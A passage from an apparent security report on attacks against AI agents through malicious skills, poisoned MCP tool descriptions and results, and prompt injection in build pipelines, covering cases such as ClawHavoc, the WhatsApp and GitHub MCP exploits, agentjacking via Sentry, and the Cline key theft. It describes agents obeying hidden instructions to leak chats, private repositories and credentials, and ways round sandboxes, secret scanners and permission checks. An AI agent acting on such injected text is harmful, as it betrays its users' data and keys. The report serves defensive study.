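Scanners work less well on a skill's instructions. Attackers can reword them, as with any prompt injection, and a request that is harmful in one skill may be the whole purpose of another. Koc and colleagues describe a skill that copies a user's meeting notes to local files, using the notes program's login. One scanner gave it the maximum risk score of 100, but ClawHub rated it clean because the skill openly states what it does. ClawHub marked another skill, a remote control for Roku televisions, as suspicious even though it came from a known OpenClaw maintainer, because it also accepted commands through channels that its description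 did not properly disclose.

A scanner can compare a skill's description with its contents in this way, but it cannot determine what a particular user expects or how a particular model with access to other tools and data will interpret an instruction.

So far, attackers have mostly used written instructions to deliver ordinary malware. *Do Not Mention This to the User* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) catalogued 632 harmful elements in malicious skills, with 84.2% in the main instruction file and 8.5% in executable code. *MalSkillBench* (2026) examined 703 malicious skills from ClawHub, of which 607 (86.3%) contained instructions for the user or agent to install a fake prerequisite. The malware was usually a familiar kind, such as a password stealer.

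*MalSkillBench* also tested scanners on a larger set that included artificial examples. One scanner found only 8.7% of the malicious skills. Another found 84%, but 43% of its alarms were false.

### The ClawHavoc campaign

Koi researcher Oren Yomtov audited all 2,857 skills on ClawHub with the help of an OpenClaw agent and checked each finding himself. The audit found 341 malicious skills. Koi attributed 335 of them to one campaign, which it named ClawHavoc.

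The 335 skills had professional-looking documentation and appeared useful. The largest group, 111 skills, offered cryptocurrency tools. Others were advertised as ways to summarise YouTube videos or keep software up to date, and 29 had names similar to that of ClawHub's own installation tool. Each supposedly required an additional program and directed the user to an outside page to get it. Mac users received Atomic Stealer, a password stealer that criminals rent for $500 to $1,000 a month. Windows users received a program that recorded their keystrokes, in a password-protected archive that antivirus software could not inspect.

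OpenSourceMalware, which reported on the same campaign separately, noted that the attackers needed no technical exploit. They relied on persuasion and on the lack of review before publication.

The six remaining skills used other methods. Three required a fake authentication tool. Two contained working code for searching a betting market, with a hidden backdoor that opened during normal use. The last was disguised as a weather tool and sent OpenClaw's stored access keys to an outside address.

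According to Koi, Atomic Stealer can take saved passwords, browser data, documents, Telegram sessions, server login keys and the contents of more than 60 types of cryptocurrency wallet. Koi identifies no victims or losses, but this was a real attack rather than a demonstration. Criminals had put working malware on a public marketplace, and VPNCentral reports thousands of downloads.

Reports of the campaign's size soon diverged. On 16 February Koi raised its total to 824 malicious skills out of more than 10,700. This was more than double its earlier count, but the share had fallen from 12% to under 8%. VPNCentral cites a count by the Chinese security company Antiy of 1,184 malicious packages by 5 February. They came from 12 accounts, one of which had uploaded 677. Antiy's count may include repeated uploads of the same skill.

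*SKILLLITE* (2026) repeats a statement by Cisco that more than 800 malicious skills made up about 20% of the marketplace, which implies a total of about 4,000 skills. ClawHub was about that size earlier in February, when the security company Snyk scanned 3,984 skills, so the 20% probably comes from dividing a later count of malicious skills by an earlier count of all skills.

### How ClawHub responded

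That same month, ClawHub began sending each new skill to VirusTotal, which checks files with dozens of antivirus programs. VirusTotal also has a language model read the skill and describe what it does. ClawHub approves skills rated benign, puts a warning on suspicious ones and blocks downloads of malicious ones. It rescans every active skill daily. In its announcement, OpenClaw called the measure "not a silver bullet" and acknowledged that a harmful instruction in plain language would not match any virus signature.

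Unit 42 looked at what got through between February and May and found five malicious skills that ClawHub had not blocked:

- Two posed as assistants for the trading site TradingView and used the same fake prerequisite as ClawHavoc, with new servers behind it. ClawHub's audit had passed one of them and given no verdict on the other.
- One contained a file padded with so much filler that scanners declined to read it. The security company JFrog had disclosed this skill in March, yet people could still download it in mid-May.
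- One was the financial adviser with the referral links.
- One made agents pool their users' cryptocurrency to buy a new token, which the operator had bought first at the lowest price.

OpenClaw deleted all five skills after Unit 42 reported them. Five is a small number in a marketplace of tens of thousands, but Unit 42 did not claim to have found every malicious one. The TradingView skills are the most worrying because ClawHub missed a pattern already well known from more than 300 other skills. Palo Alto Networks sells protection against such attacks, including a product from Koi.

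In June, ClawHub added NVIDIA's SkillSpector as a third scanner, alongside VirusTotal and its own scanner for dangerous patterns in code and text. SkillSpector checks for hidden instructions, excessive permissions and differences between a skill's description and its behavior. A language model then rates each skill clean, suspicious or malicious based on all three results and the publisher's history. Each skill also gets a "Skill Card" that lists its publisher, capabilities and review findings. According to OpenClaw, SkillSpector's warnings alone do not block a skill.

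Koc and colleagues, who work at the OpenClaw Foundation and NVIDIA, compared the three scanners on all 67,453 skills. At least one scanner flagged 35,600 skills, but all three flagged only 468. Of the flagged skills, 81.9% had a warning from only one scanner. SkillSpector flagged nearly half of all skills, VirusTotal 7.8%, and the pattern search 6.6%.

The paper concludes that the scanners detect different kinds of risk, noting that VirusTotal flagged 72.8% of the skills rated malicious while SkillSpector flagged only 6.8%. The second figure is misleading because SkillSpector had no result for 192 of the 206 malicious skills and flagged all of the other 14. These data therefore can't show whether it is poor at recognising malware. The low overlap between scanners across the whole marketplace is better evidence for using several of them.

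### Why published rates differ

Estimates of the share of bad skills range from 0.16% to more than a third, mostly because researchers count different things. A malicious skill has an author who intends harm, while a vulnerable one may be the work of an honest but careless author. Text that resembles a prompt injection appeared in 433 skills on ClawHub (0.6%), but a skill that teaches security testing could include such text as an example.

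Two large studies led by Yi Liu show how much the rates depend on the definition. Both took their data from skills.rest and skillsmp.com, which list skills from public GitHub projects, so their rates do not describe ClawHub.

*Agent Skills in the Wild* collected 42,447 skills in December 2025 and kept 31,132 after removing duplicates, very short files and skills not in English. Automated scanners picked out 12,847 candidates, and a language model flagged 8,126 of them as having a weakness, or 26.1% of the skills kept. The most common problems were ways for data to leak (13.3%) and excessive privileges (11.8%). On 200 hand-labelled skills, 86.7% of the system's warnings were correct, and it found 82.5% of the vulnerable skills.

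The 26.1% includes skills with minor faults, such as failing to specify which version of a component to install, and legitimate security tools, which do dangerous things by design. The team rated 5.2% of skills high-severity, with patterns "strongly suggesting malicious intent", but its method could not establish intent.

The second study, *Do Not Mention This to the User*, tried to do so by running the skills. It began with 98,380 skills in January 2026, of which 4,287 matched suspicious patterns. The researchers ran each of these in a container with fake passwords and keys and recorded what it did. They then examined the 762 that behaved suspiciously. Two reviewers confirmed 157 as malicious, 0.16% of the total and about one-thirtieth of the high-severity share in the earlier study. One publisher, who imitated well-known brands, was responsible for 54.1% of the malicious skills. The marketplaces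 removed all 157 after the researchers reported them.

The 0.16% is a minimum. Each run lasted at most 60 seconds, so a skill designed to wait longer would have escaped detection. When the researchers examined a tenth of the suspicious skills they had not confirmed, 1.9% were attacks they had missed. At that rate, there would be about 80 more among the rest. Another 93.2% of the sample had triggers that never fired during the test, and the study does not establish what those would have done.

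| Source | Skills examined | What was counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Koi, 1 February | 2,857 on ClawHub | Malicious, checked by a researcher | 11.9% |
| Koi, 16 February | Over 10,700 on ClawHub | Malicious | Under 8% |
| Koc and colleagues | 67,453 on ClawHub | Rated malicious by a language model | 0.3% |
| Koc and colleagues | 67,453 on ClawHub | Rated suspicious by a language model | 37.8% |
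| Liu, Wang and colleagues | 31,132 on two other sites | At least one weakness, deliberate or not | 26.1% |
| Liu, Chen and colleagues | 98,380 on the same two sites | Malicious behaviour confirmed by running the skill | 0.16% |

Timing also affects the counts. Koi ran its first audit at the height of one campaign, before ClawHub began scanning skills. Koc and colleagues counted the skills still listed nearly four months later, after many removals, and they warn against using their figures to estimate how common malicious skills are. ClawHub's "malicious" rating also covers some tools that would not harm the person installing them, such as one that promotes ways around websites' bot checks.

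These rates don't measure how much damage a legitimate skill could do if someone misused it. *Beyond Maliciousness* (2026) treats that potential damage as a separate quantity. It cites a study of 473 popular skills, most of which could be made to carry out a malicious action under some configuration.

### Whether agents follow malicious skills

A malicious skill does harm only if the agent or the user follows it. In *Towards a Risk Assessment of Malicious Skill Files in Coding Agents*, Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) tested this with the Australian toll-road company Transurban. They took 471 commands from a public library of attack techniques and had each of six language models write an innocent-sounding description for every command, producing 2,826 skill files. Every file presented its command as a required preparatory step.

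The researchers placed each file in a software project and asked an agent to build a simple web app there. Gemini CLI followed the malicious step in 95.5 to 96.1% of runs and Qwen Code in 71.6 to 74.0%, depending on how the team corrected the automated scoring. The results were almost the same whichever model had written the description. The agents explicitly refused on safety grounds in only 2% of all runs. When an attack failed, the agent had usually overlooked the step or mentioned it without committing to run it.

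Several choices in the test favoured the attacker. The harness approved every action automatically, so no user could stop a command. The request told the agent to review the available skills and carry out the necessary steps without asking. A run also counted as a success if the agent only said it would execute the command. The results therefore show how readily these agents accept a bad instruction when no user can intervene, but not how often an attack would succeed against someone who reviews each command. Such a user might well approve a request for a routine preparatory step.

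The choice of agents limits the result further. Yang and colleagues tested Gemini CLI and Qwen Code because Transurban had them available, and ran each on a single model, Gemini 3 Flash for the first and Qwen3-Coder-Plus for the second. The agents differed by more than 20 percentage points overall. For commands that send data out, Gemini CLI complied in 95.5% of runs and Qwen Code in 38.5%. Because the differences are so large, the figures can't be extended to Claude Code, Codex or newer models. The Qwen Code result is also less certain because the three language models that judged the runs agreed on it no more often than chance, although the final labels agreed well with those of human reviewers.

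All of the commands in that test came from a catalogue of attacks, but *Skill-Inject* (2026) also tests instructions that might be legitimate. Its 23 skills cover areas such as document processing, payments and healthcare, and the benchmark pairs injected instructions with real tasks in 202 combinations. In 76 of these, no agent should ever carry out the instruction. In the other 126, whether the instruction is acceptable depends on the context. For example, sending a backup to an outside server may be company policy or theft. An agent that refused all such instructions would resist every attack but be of little use, so the benchmark measures the trade-off between safety and usefulness.

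### Review, signing and permissions

Review before publication covers only what a skill contains at that moment. In June 2026 a security firm demonstrated this limit with a harmless-looking skill that directed agents to instructions on an outside page. According to *Anatomy of a Malicious AI Skill* (Hoppe, 2026), the skill passed every check and entered popular marketplaces, and the firm then replaced the page's content. Daily scans of the skill's files would not detect such a change, because those files stay the same.

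Attackers have also copied existing skills and later added code to steal credentials, according to TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever*. One family of these skills reached 1.7 million downloads, although download counts don't measure victims. Repeated scans can catch this kind of change, and so can a harness that installs a fixed version and requires approval before updating it.

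A digital signature shows who published a file and whether anyone has altered it since. It would help against impostors and tampering, but a criminal can sign malware too. Signing was still only a proposal at ClawHub at the end of May. Attackers can also misuse legitimately signed files. In the TrojanPony campaign, which began in July, fake "improved" versions of popular coding skills included a genuine, validly signed updater for the text editor Notepad++, which then loaded the attacker's unsigned code.

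Removing a skill from a marketplace does not remove the copies people have already made. ThreatRoundup's *Fake ‘Improved’ Claude Skills Are Planting a Windows Trojan* (2026) reports that the original TrojanPony account had disappeared by late November, but 487 public code repositories still carried the malware. One of the skills was still listed on another marketplace, skills.sh, where it had passed three security audits.

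OpenClaw advises users to start with publishers they trust, but this advice is harder to follow when the agent does the searching. In tests by the security company Island, Claude Code, Gemini and ChatGPT all found malicious repositories on their own while looking for new skills or tools and could then pass the attacker's installation instructions to the user.

Limiting an agent's permissions helps even when review fails, but some skills expand those permissions. In Claude Code, a skill can list tools that the agent may use without asking until the user's next message. The list does not restrict the agent to those tools. *Scanning the Harness* (Kapner, Soceanu et al., 2026) reports overly broad lists in 101 of 2,660 public agent setups (3.8%) and 19 of 511 skill collections (3.7%). The study did not test whether anyone had abused these lists. A user's own rules that block a tool or require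 approval still apply, so a careful user can keep control of the most dangerous tools.

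## The Model Context Protocol: tools and data from outside servers

While a skill gives an agent written instructions, the Model Context Protocol (MCP) connects it to other programs, such as an email service, a company database or GitHub. Anthropic created MCP in late 2024 as a common standard, so that a company can write one server for all compatible agents. Tom's Hardware reports that OpenAI, Google and most makers of AI coding tools have adopted it, and that Anthropic donated it to the Linux Foundation's Agentic AI Foundation in December 2025. By April 2025, about five months after the release, researchers were publishing attacks on it.

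### How an agent uses a server

The part of the harness that connects to a server is the client. A typical exchange goes like this:

1. The user adds a server. A local server is a program on the user's own computer, which the client starts. A remote server runs elsewhere, and the client reaches it over the web.
2. The client requests the server's list of tools. For each tool, the server returns a name, a description in plain language and the values the tool needs.
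3. The harness adds these descriptions to the model's input, next to those from every other connected server.
4. When the model calls one of the tools, the client passes the call to the server, often after asking the user, and returns the server's result to the model.

Tool descriptions are in plain language because the model relies on them to choose which tool to call. TechRepublic's *Microsoft Flags MCP Tool Descriptions as Hidden AI Agent Attack Path* explains that, under the MCP specification, a model can discover tools and call them automatically when they seem relevant to the context.

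This design gives outsiders two ways to add text to the model's context. Whoever controls the server writes the tool descriptions, which the model receives even if it never uses the tools. Tool results can contain text from anyone, such as a customer's email or a stranger's bug report, even when the server's operator is honest. Local servers can also run code directly on the user's machine, as Beretta, Carlock and Pease point out, so a malicious one is as dangerous as any other malicious package.

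### The WhatsApp demonstration

In April 2025 the Swiss security company Invariant Labs showed that one server's description could change how an agent used another server. The company's *WhatsApp MCP Exploited* (2025) describes a user who has connected the coding agent Cursor to two servers. One is a genuine server for reading and sending WhatsApp messages. The other belongs to the attacker and offers a tool that returns a fact of the day.

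In the trivial tool's description, the attacker hid instructions for the model to send the user's next WhatsApp message to the attacker's number and include earlier conversations in it. The harness places all tool descriptions in the same input, so the model applied these instructions to the genuine WhatsApp tool and used it to send the user's chat history to the attacker.

The user had approved the attacker's tool and was asked again before the message was sent, but neither step prevented the theft. The tool's description was harmless when the user installed the server. The server switched to a hostile description the second time it started, and the client did not report the change. The agent never called the attacker's tool, so the only approval prompt was for the trusted WhatsApp tool. That prompt showed an unfamiliar phone number and what looked like a short greeting, with the stolen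 text out of view to the right.

Putting the attacker's server in a sandbox would not have stopped this, because the server only had to supply text.

Invariant Labs then repeated the attack without a malicious server. The researchers sent the user a WhatsApp message containing instructions, and the agent read it while listing recent chats. This time it leaked the user's contacts. This attack was somewhat harder, and required disguising the instructions as part of the surrounding data. The researchers suggest that models may give less weight to tool results than to tool descriptions, partly because of their training. If so, a poisoned description is more dangerous than a poisoned result, but the researchers did not measure success rates for either.

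Both attacks were demonstrations, and others soon described variations on the first. Trail of Bits' *How MCP servers can steal your conversation history* (2025) presents a tool description that makes the model forward the whole conversation when the user types a common phrase. Microsoft (2025) warned in the same month that the operator of a remote server can rewrite its tool descriptions after users have approved them. In 2026 Microsoft illustrated this danger with a hypothetical finance agent whose invoice tool keeps its name and visible summary while its full description changes. The agent then attaches data on unpaid invoices to an otherwise routine request.

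### Public and private repositories on GitHub

A month after the WhatsApp demonstration, Invariant Labs attacked an agent that used only GitHub's official server. GitHub stores software projects in public or private repositories, and a developer who connects an agent to GitHub often gives it access to both. Anyone can file an issue, such as a bug report, on a typical public repository.

Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) describes a test with Claude Desktop running Claude 4 Opus, then a very recent model. The researchers filed an issue containing hidden instructions on a public repository for a Pac-Man game. When the repository's owner asked the agent to look at the open issues, it read the planted one, opened the owner's private repositories, and put what it found there in a proposed change to the public project. Anyone could then read the names of the owner's private projects,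 a plan to move to South America, and the owner's salary.

By default, Claude Desktop asks for approval before each tool call. Invariant Labs argues that many users choose "Always Allow" and stop watching the calls, but the test does not show how many do.

The server fetched an issue, read files and submitted a change, all with the owner's valid login, so it had no bug to fix. The researchers therefore concluded that GitHub could not solve the problem by changing the server, and DevClass' *Researchers warn of prompt injection vulnerability in GitHub MCP* reported that it had no obvious fix. Willison, in *GitHub MCP Exploited*, noted that this one server supplied all three conditions for data theft. With EchoLeak, Microsoft could at least close the unusual route by which data left Copilot, but in the GitHub case data left through a normal feature that developers use every day.

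Invariant Labs recommends limiting an agent to one repository per session, a rule that its own security product can enforce. The rule would have stopped the attack, since the agent could not have opened the private repositories after reading the public issue. It would also stop an agent from updating two related projects in the same session.

In August 2025 GitHub added a narrower protection to its server, which now checks tool calls involving public repositories for passwords and access keys. GitHub (2025) presents this partly as a defence against prompt injection. Software can find credentials fairly reliably because they have recognisable formats, but a salary or a plan to move abroad has no such format, so this kind of check would probably have missed everything that leaked in the demonstration.

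### The postmark-mcp package

The first publicly documented malicious MCP server worked without prompt injection. Postmark, a service that companies use to send email from their software, had written an MCP server and put the code on GitHub, but says it had not published the server on npm, the main public collection of JavaScript packages. Someone else copied the code and uploaded it to npm under the same name, postmark-mcp.

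The first 15 or so versions of the package worked as expected. Version 1.0.16 added one line of code that sent a blind copy of every outgoing email to an address controlled by the developer. The security company Koi noticed the change and made it public in September 2025.

The model could not detect the theft. It called a tool to send an email, and the server added the extra recipient using code that never entered the model's input. The model then received confirmation that the email had gone out. Snyk's *Malicious MCP Server on npm postmark-mcp Harvests Emails* therefore classes it as a code backdoor rather than a prompt-based attack.

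The tool's developer first uploaded the package on 15 September and released the malicious version on 17 September, according to The Hacker News (2025). Snyk's timeline also shows all the versions appearing within about two days. These dates do not support Koi's account that users had trusted the tool for months before it became malicious. The developer may have wanted a long version history to make the package look established.

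Koi estimated that 3,000 to 15,000 emails were stolen each day. It assumed that the package had 1,500 downloads a week, that 20% of these led to active use by about 300 organisations, and that each organisation sent 10 to 50 emails a day. But The Hacker News reports only 1,643 downloads in total, barely more than Koi's figure for a single week. Koi calls the result a guess, and it named no victims.

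Even so, this was an attack on real users, unlike the WhatsApp and GitHub cases. The malicious version was available for about eight days at most. The developer deleted the package after Koi contacted them, and Snyk found it gone by 25 September. Installed copies kept working, and kept copying emails, until users uninstalled them.

### Hostile text from honest servers

In 2026 researchers returned to the weakness behind the GitHub case, in which a genuine server delivers text written by a stranger. Tenet Security, a security company, used this weakness to get agents to run code, a more serious outcome than in the GitHub case.

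Tenet's attack, which it calls "agentjacking", used Sentry, a service that collects error reports from websites and apps. Websites that use Sentry include a key in their code so that visitors' browsers can report crashes. The key only permits sending reports, and Sentry documents it as safe to publish, but anyone who finds it can submit a false report.

*New "Agentjacking" Attacks Could Hijack AI Coding Agents* (Muncaster, 2026) describes how Tenet wrote error reports that included a supposed fix, formatted like Sentry's own advice. When a developer asked a coding agent to deal with unresolved errors, the agent fetched the report through Sentry's MCP server and carried out the fix by downloading and running a package with the developer's full permissions. A malicious package could have stolen passwords, cloud access keys and private code.

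Tenet Security's *A Fake Bug Report Hijacks Your AI Coding Agent* (2026) reports that Tenet found 2,388 organisations with usable public keys and saw more than 100 agents act on its fake bug reports. The first figure counts the organisations to which an attacker could send a false report, whether or not they let an agent read it. The second is better evidence of danger. According to TechSpective (2026), the agents belonged to more than 100 organisations, one of them worth about $250 billion. Hackread's *Agentjacking* says the agents ran Tenet's own test package, so these were demonstrations, though on the agents of real companies.

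Tenet also reported an 85% attack success rate across popular agents, including Claude Code, Cursor and Codex. Some of them ran the code even after being told to ignore untrusted data. Coverage of the research omits the number of attempts and the agents' approval settings, so this rate cannot be compared with rates from other tests.

Tenet informed Sentry on 3 June 2026 and published its findings six days later. The Next Web's *Agentjacking* reports that Sentry acknowledged the problem but declined to fix its cause, calling it "technically not defensible". Sentry blocked only one piece of text from Tenet's attack. Its position is understandable, because an error report has to contain whatever text the failing program produced, and a visitor's browser must be able to send it without a password. Tenet concludes that only a check on the agent as it runs can catch the attack. Tenet sells security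 for AI agents, but its conclusion fits how the attack works. TechSpective reported in August that Cloudflare and Datadog use similar public keys.

On 21 July, Manifold Security disclosed a similar weakness in Microsoft's official server for Azure DevOps, a service that companies use to manage software projects (*Invisible Ink*, 2026). The attacker needed access to one project at the target company, as a contractor might have. They proposed a change to the project's code and included a comment in the description that web browsers do not display but the server passes to the agent.

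*Azure DevOps Prompt Injection Targets AI Coding Agents* (Underhill, 2026) describes a case in which a colleague asked an agent to review the change. The agent followed the hidden comment, used the reviewer's permissions to read confidential wiki pages in a project the attacker could not access, and posted them where the attacker could see them. This is another example of Hardy's confused deputy, in which the agent misused the reviewer's access much as Hardy's compiler misused its own.

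Microsoft already had a partial defence called spotlighting, which marks untrusted text to help the model recognise it. The server applied it to wiki pages and build pipelines but not to descriptions of proposed changes. Microsoft can fix this ordinary bug, but the researchers warn that spotlighting makes injection harder without ruling it out. Microsoft acknowledged the report and began to assess it, but Underhill gives no date for a fix.

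### The dispute over starting local servers

A client starts a local server by running a command on the user's computer. If an outsider can change the command, the client will run whatever program the outsider chooses. In 2026 the security company OX Security argued in *The Mother of All AI Supply Chains* that this was a critical flaw in MCP itself. The company traced the flaw to a design decision in Anthropic's official development kits and said it exposes software with over 150 million downloads and up to 200,000 servers.

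Anthropic declined to change the protocol and called the behaviour "expected". VentureBeat's *200,000 MCP servers expose a command execution flaw* notes that this word was Anthropic's only on-the-record comment. OX is the source of the fuller argument attributed to Anthropic, that the default is secure and that developers must check what goes into the command.

That argument is partly persuasive, because any program that starts other programs must run commands, and a user who chooses to start a server has authorised the command that starts it. The danger arises when a product lets someone other than its user supply the command. OX found this weakness in many products, and its research led to more than ten CVEs rated high or critical, in LiteLLM, Langflow, Windsurf and others. The same weakness can arise when a coding agent accepts server settings from a project's files.

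Microsoft found another example in AutoGen Studio, an interface for trying out agents. A web page that an agent visited could reach AutoGen Studio's local MCP connection and start processes on the computer. So many teams have made the same mistake that a shared cause seems likely, which supports OX's case for safer defaults in the development kits. For example, the kits could refuse to start any program that isn't on a short list. This would be only a partial fix, because many legitimate servers start through general-purpose launchers that can run almost anything.

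The CVEs are firmer evidence of the danger than OX's totals, because each CVE identifies a product that someone can repair. Downloads include repeat installations and automated copies, and a server that only its owner can configure is not open to this attack.

### What authorization, registries and version pinning change

MCP's authorization rules apply to servers reached over the web. Local servers fall outside them and typically take their access keys from the user's settings. The rules build on OAuth, the standard that lets people give one service limited access to their account on another without sharing a password. They keep strangers from using a server directly, and narrow permissions limit the damage an agent can do. In the GitHub and Azure DevOps cases, however, the agent had a valid login and stayed within its permissions. Authorization would have helped only if the user had granted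 access to fewer projects.

Registries can make impostors easier to spot. The official MCP registry, which opened as a preview in September 2025, requires publishers to prove that they control the GitHub account or web domain in a server's name. A user looking there for Postmark's server would have had a way to tell the company's own package from a copy, whereas on npm a stranger had been able to take an unused name. A server's listing in the registry does not guarantee that its code is safe. The registry also does not prevent agentjacking, which used Sentry's real server.

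Anyone who had pinned postmark-mcp to a version earlier than 1.0.16 would have avoided the backdoor, while a client that fetched the newest version at each start would have installed it automatically. But the package had been on npm for only two days when 1.0.16 was released, and people who first installed it later would have pinned the malicious version.

Pinning would not have prevented the WhatsApp attack either, because the attacker's server changed its description on the second start without a code update. With a remote server, the user usually has no package to pin. In both cases, the client can protect the user by saving the descriptions the user approved and asking for approval again if they change. It can also show the full contents of a tool call, including text that does not fit in the window.

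Neither measure protects against hostile results, which differ each time and which the user has asked the agent to read. A client could keep servers apart, so that an agent reading public bug reports cannot access private files or the command line. But that agent could not fix the bugs it reads about, and developers connect Sentry to a coding agent so that it can fix them.

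## Coding agents in automated build pipelines

Many software projects now run agents inside their build pipelines, the automated systems that test code and publish new versions. These agents start on their own when a stranger files an issue or proposes a change, whereas in the attacks through Sentry and Azure DevOps, a developer had to ask an agent to read the hostile text. In February 2026 someone used a key from such a pipeline to publish an unauthorized version of Cline, an open-source coding agent.

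### Why pipelines hold keys

GitHub's pipeline service is GitHub Actions. A project's workflows are files that list jobs and the events that start them, such as a new issue or a nightly schedule. GitHub runs each job on a runner, usually a temporary virtual machine. Depending on the workflow, the runner may receive the project's code, a GitHub access token, cloud passwords and publishing keys (Microsoft, 2026).

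The pipeline needs publishing keys because it releases software with nobody present. A registry such as npm accepts a new version from anyone with a valid key, and many users install updates automatically, so an attacker who steals one key can send malicious code to all of them.

Conventional build workflows follow fixed scripts, while a coding agent reads an issue and decides what to do about it. A stranger who opens an issue can therefore give text to a program that may have access to the project's keys.

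Coding agents are common in build pipelines. *GitInject* (Isbarov, Suleymanov and colleagues, 2026) reports a GitHub search from September 2026 that found about 30,300 workflow files mentioning Anthropic's Claude Code Action, 2,200 mentioning OpenAI's Codex Action and 1,600 mentioning Google's Gemini CLI Action. Not all of these respond to strangers. *Comment and Control* (Fendley, Liu and colleagues, 2026) examined 112,568 workflows from active projects and identified 4,174 that an outsider could hijack, for example to steal credentials. The affected projects included Langflow and the MCP project's own collection of servers. The researchers ran their tests on private copies with fake secrets.

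A workflow can be vulnerable even if its model has no tools. *Demystifying and Detecting Agentic Workflow Injection Vulnerabilities in GitHub Actions* (2026) found official examples from Google and GitHub that passed a model's answer to a later script. A stranger could influence the answer by opening an issue, and the script then used that answer while running with the workflow's permissions.

### From an issue title to a release

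On 21 December 2025, Cline's developers added a workflow in which Claude sorted new issues. Any GitHub user could start the workflow by opening an issue, and Claude could run shell commands. Cline's *Post-mortem* (2026) says the workflow could read the project's code and write to issues, but could not change the code. It also had no publishing keys.

The security researcher Adnan Khan nevertheless found a route to those keys, which he describes in *Clinejection* (2026):

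1. An attacker writes instructions in the title of an issue, and the workflow copies the title into the model's input.
2. The agent follows the instructions and runs the attacker's code on the runner.
3. The code replaces files in the cache, a store of reusable files that the job shares with other workflows in the project.
4. The nightly release job loads the altered files, which run the attacker's code where the publishing keys are available.
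5. The attacker uses the keys to publish a new version.

Cline's keys for publishing nightly test versions also worked for publishing the main product. This was because two marketplaces for editor extensions tie keys to a publisher rather than to a single extension, and Cline used one npm package for both kinds of release.

### What Khan showed and what the attacker did

Khan tested the first two steps in a copy of Cline's project, using his own API key. Claude Opus 4.5 ran the planted code in every attempt. For the remaining steps, he relied on Cline's public workflow files and his earlier research, in which he used the same cache technique against other projects.

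Someone other than Khan seems to have attacked the real pipeline. Between 31 January and 3 February, Cline's nightly jobs failed in an unusual way that matched the traces left by a cache-attack tool Khan had published. *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent* concludes that the attacker found Khan's test before he announced it and then used it on Cline. On 10 February, an anonymous person emailed Khan, claiming to have working Cline keys.

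At 3:26 a.m. Pacific time on 17 February, an attacker used Cline's npm key to publish version 2.3.0 of its command-line program. SafeDep's *AI Agent Cline v2.3.0 Compromised* notes that nobody has publicly confirmed how the attacker stole the key. Khan calls the issue-sorting agent the most obvious way in, so this supply-chain compromise probably began with a prompt injection.

### Six weeks of missed warnings

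Khan had reported the weakness on 1 January, eleven days after Cline introduced it, through GitHub's private reporting system and by email. He followed up three times, including once by direct message to Cline's chief executive, but received only an automatic ticket number. He published his findings on 9 February, and Cline removed the workflow within 30 minutes.

The developers then began replacing their keys, but they deleted the wrong npm key and left the exposed one active. npm's management page showed no active keys, so they believed they had finished. When Khan forwarded them the anonymous email, they replied on 11 February that all the old keys were invalid. Six days later, the attacker used the exposed key, which still worked. Removing the workflow took 39 days from Khan's report, and revoking the key took 47.

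The security company StepSecurity detected the unauthorized release 14 minutes after it appeared, according to times recorded by the AI Incident Database. The release stayed available for about eight hours, until Cline published a clean version. Briefly's *Cline CLI 2.3.0 Supply Chain Attack Installed OpenClaw on Developer Systems* reports StepSecurity's estimate of roughly 4,000 downloads in that time. This is close to the package's normal traffic of about 90,000 downloads a week, or some 4,300 in eight hours. An unknown share of that traffic comes from automated systems.

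The only change in the release was a script that installed OpenClaw. Cline says that the release delivered no malicious code and that nobody accessed user data. But OSV (2026), a public vulnerability database, lists it as malware. OpenClaw is a legitimate program, but these users had not chosen to install it, and it had serious security flaws at the time. Microsoft's threat researchers saw a "small but noticeable uptick" in OpenClaw installations that day.

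The attacker could have used the same key to distribute a password stealer. Cline's editor extensions were unaffected because the developers had replaced those keys correctly on 9 February. Cline had recently reported five million installations, so a malicious extension update could have done far more harm.

Cline has since removed its issue-sorting agents and stopped using the shared cache in jobs that handle publishing keys. For npm, each release job now proves its identity to the registry when it runs, so there is no permanent key to steal. Staff must also test that an old key has stopped working instead of relying on a management page.

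### The permission check in Claude Code Action

By default, Claude Code Action starts only for people who can already change the project's code. Cline had turned this protection off. RyotaK found a way around the protection when it was on (*Poisoning Claude Code*, 2026).

The check accepted every GitHub App, a type of automated account, without looking at its permissions. The check's developers had apparently assumed that a project's administrators would have installed any app that appeared there, but anyone can create an app and use it to open issues on public projects that have never installed it. Only one of the action's two modes also checked that the account belonged to a person. In the other mode, an attacker could use an app to start the agent and give it hostile instructions. The agent could then reveal credentials that gave the attacker write access to the project.

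Anthropic ran the action in the repository that holds the action's own code. An attacker who took over that repository could have sent altered code to every project that used the action. RyotaK reported the flaw on 12 January 2026, and Anthropic fixed it four days later.

A related problem took longer to fix. Anthropic's documentation described letting anyone start the agent as a significant risk, but its official example for sorting issues allowed this, and many projects copied the example. Cline's workflow had the same setting. RyotaK reported the problem on 17 January, a month before the unauthorized Cline release.

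Anthropic stopped the action from posting a public summary of its work by default, removed secrets from the environment of the commands it ran, and made it ignore text edited after it started. RyotaK found ways around several of these fixes, and the exchange continued until April. Anthropic rated the flaws 7.8 out of 10 and paid $4,800 in rewards.

Microsoft found another gap that spring. The agent's shell commands could run in a sandbox without access to the keys, but its file-reading tool ran outside the sandbox. In a lab test, Microsoft got the agent to read the Anthropic API key from the runner and print it slightly altered, so that GitHub's scanner for leaked secrets did not recognise it. Anthropic blocked this method on 5 May, six days after the report. Sood's *Claude Code Action Bug* describes a flaw in a later version, where the permission check and the filter for late comments relied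 on different events. Anthropic rated its severity 7.5.

Microsoft started its research after seeing injection attempts in public projects that used several vendors' agents. In one project, an agent added hidden malicious code to a documentation page and proposed the change. If the project had accepted the change, the code would have stolen visitors' login sessions. The project was a copy of a larger one, and Microsoft believes the attacker was using it for practice.

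### Comment and Control

On 15 April 2026 the security engineer Aonan Guan, with help from researchers at Johns Hopkins University, published attacks on three more products. SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection* lists them as Anthropic's Claude Code Security Review, Google's Gemini CLI Action and GitHub's Copilot Agent. Guan called the method "Comment and Control" because the attacker could send instructions through GitHub and retrieve the stolen keys there, for example from a comment, without needing a server.

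The three products had different safeguards:

- Claude Code Security Review copied the title of a pull request, which is a proposed change to a project's code, straight into the model's input. It did not restrict the agent's tools, according to Guan's account as republished by ThreatCluster.
- Gemini CLI Action marked outside text as untrusted and limited the agent to certain commands. The researchers added a fake section labelled as trusted, and the agent published its own API key.
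- Copilot Agent removed secrets from the environment, scanned for leaked secrets and ran behind a network firewall. Guan bypassed all three measures, according to a news report that ThreatCluster also carries.

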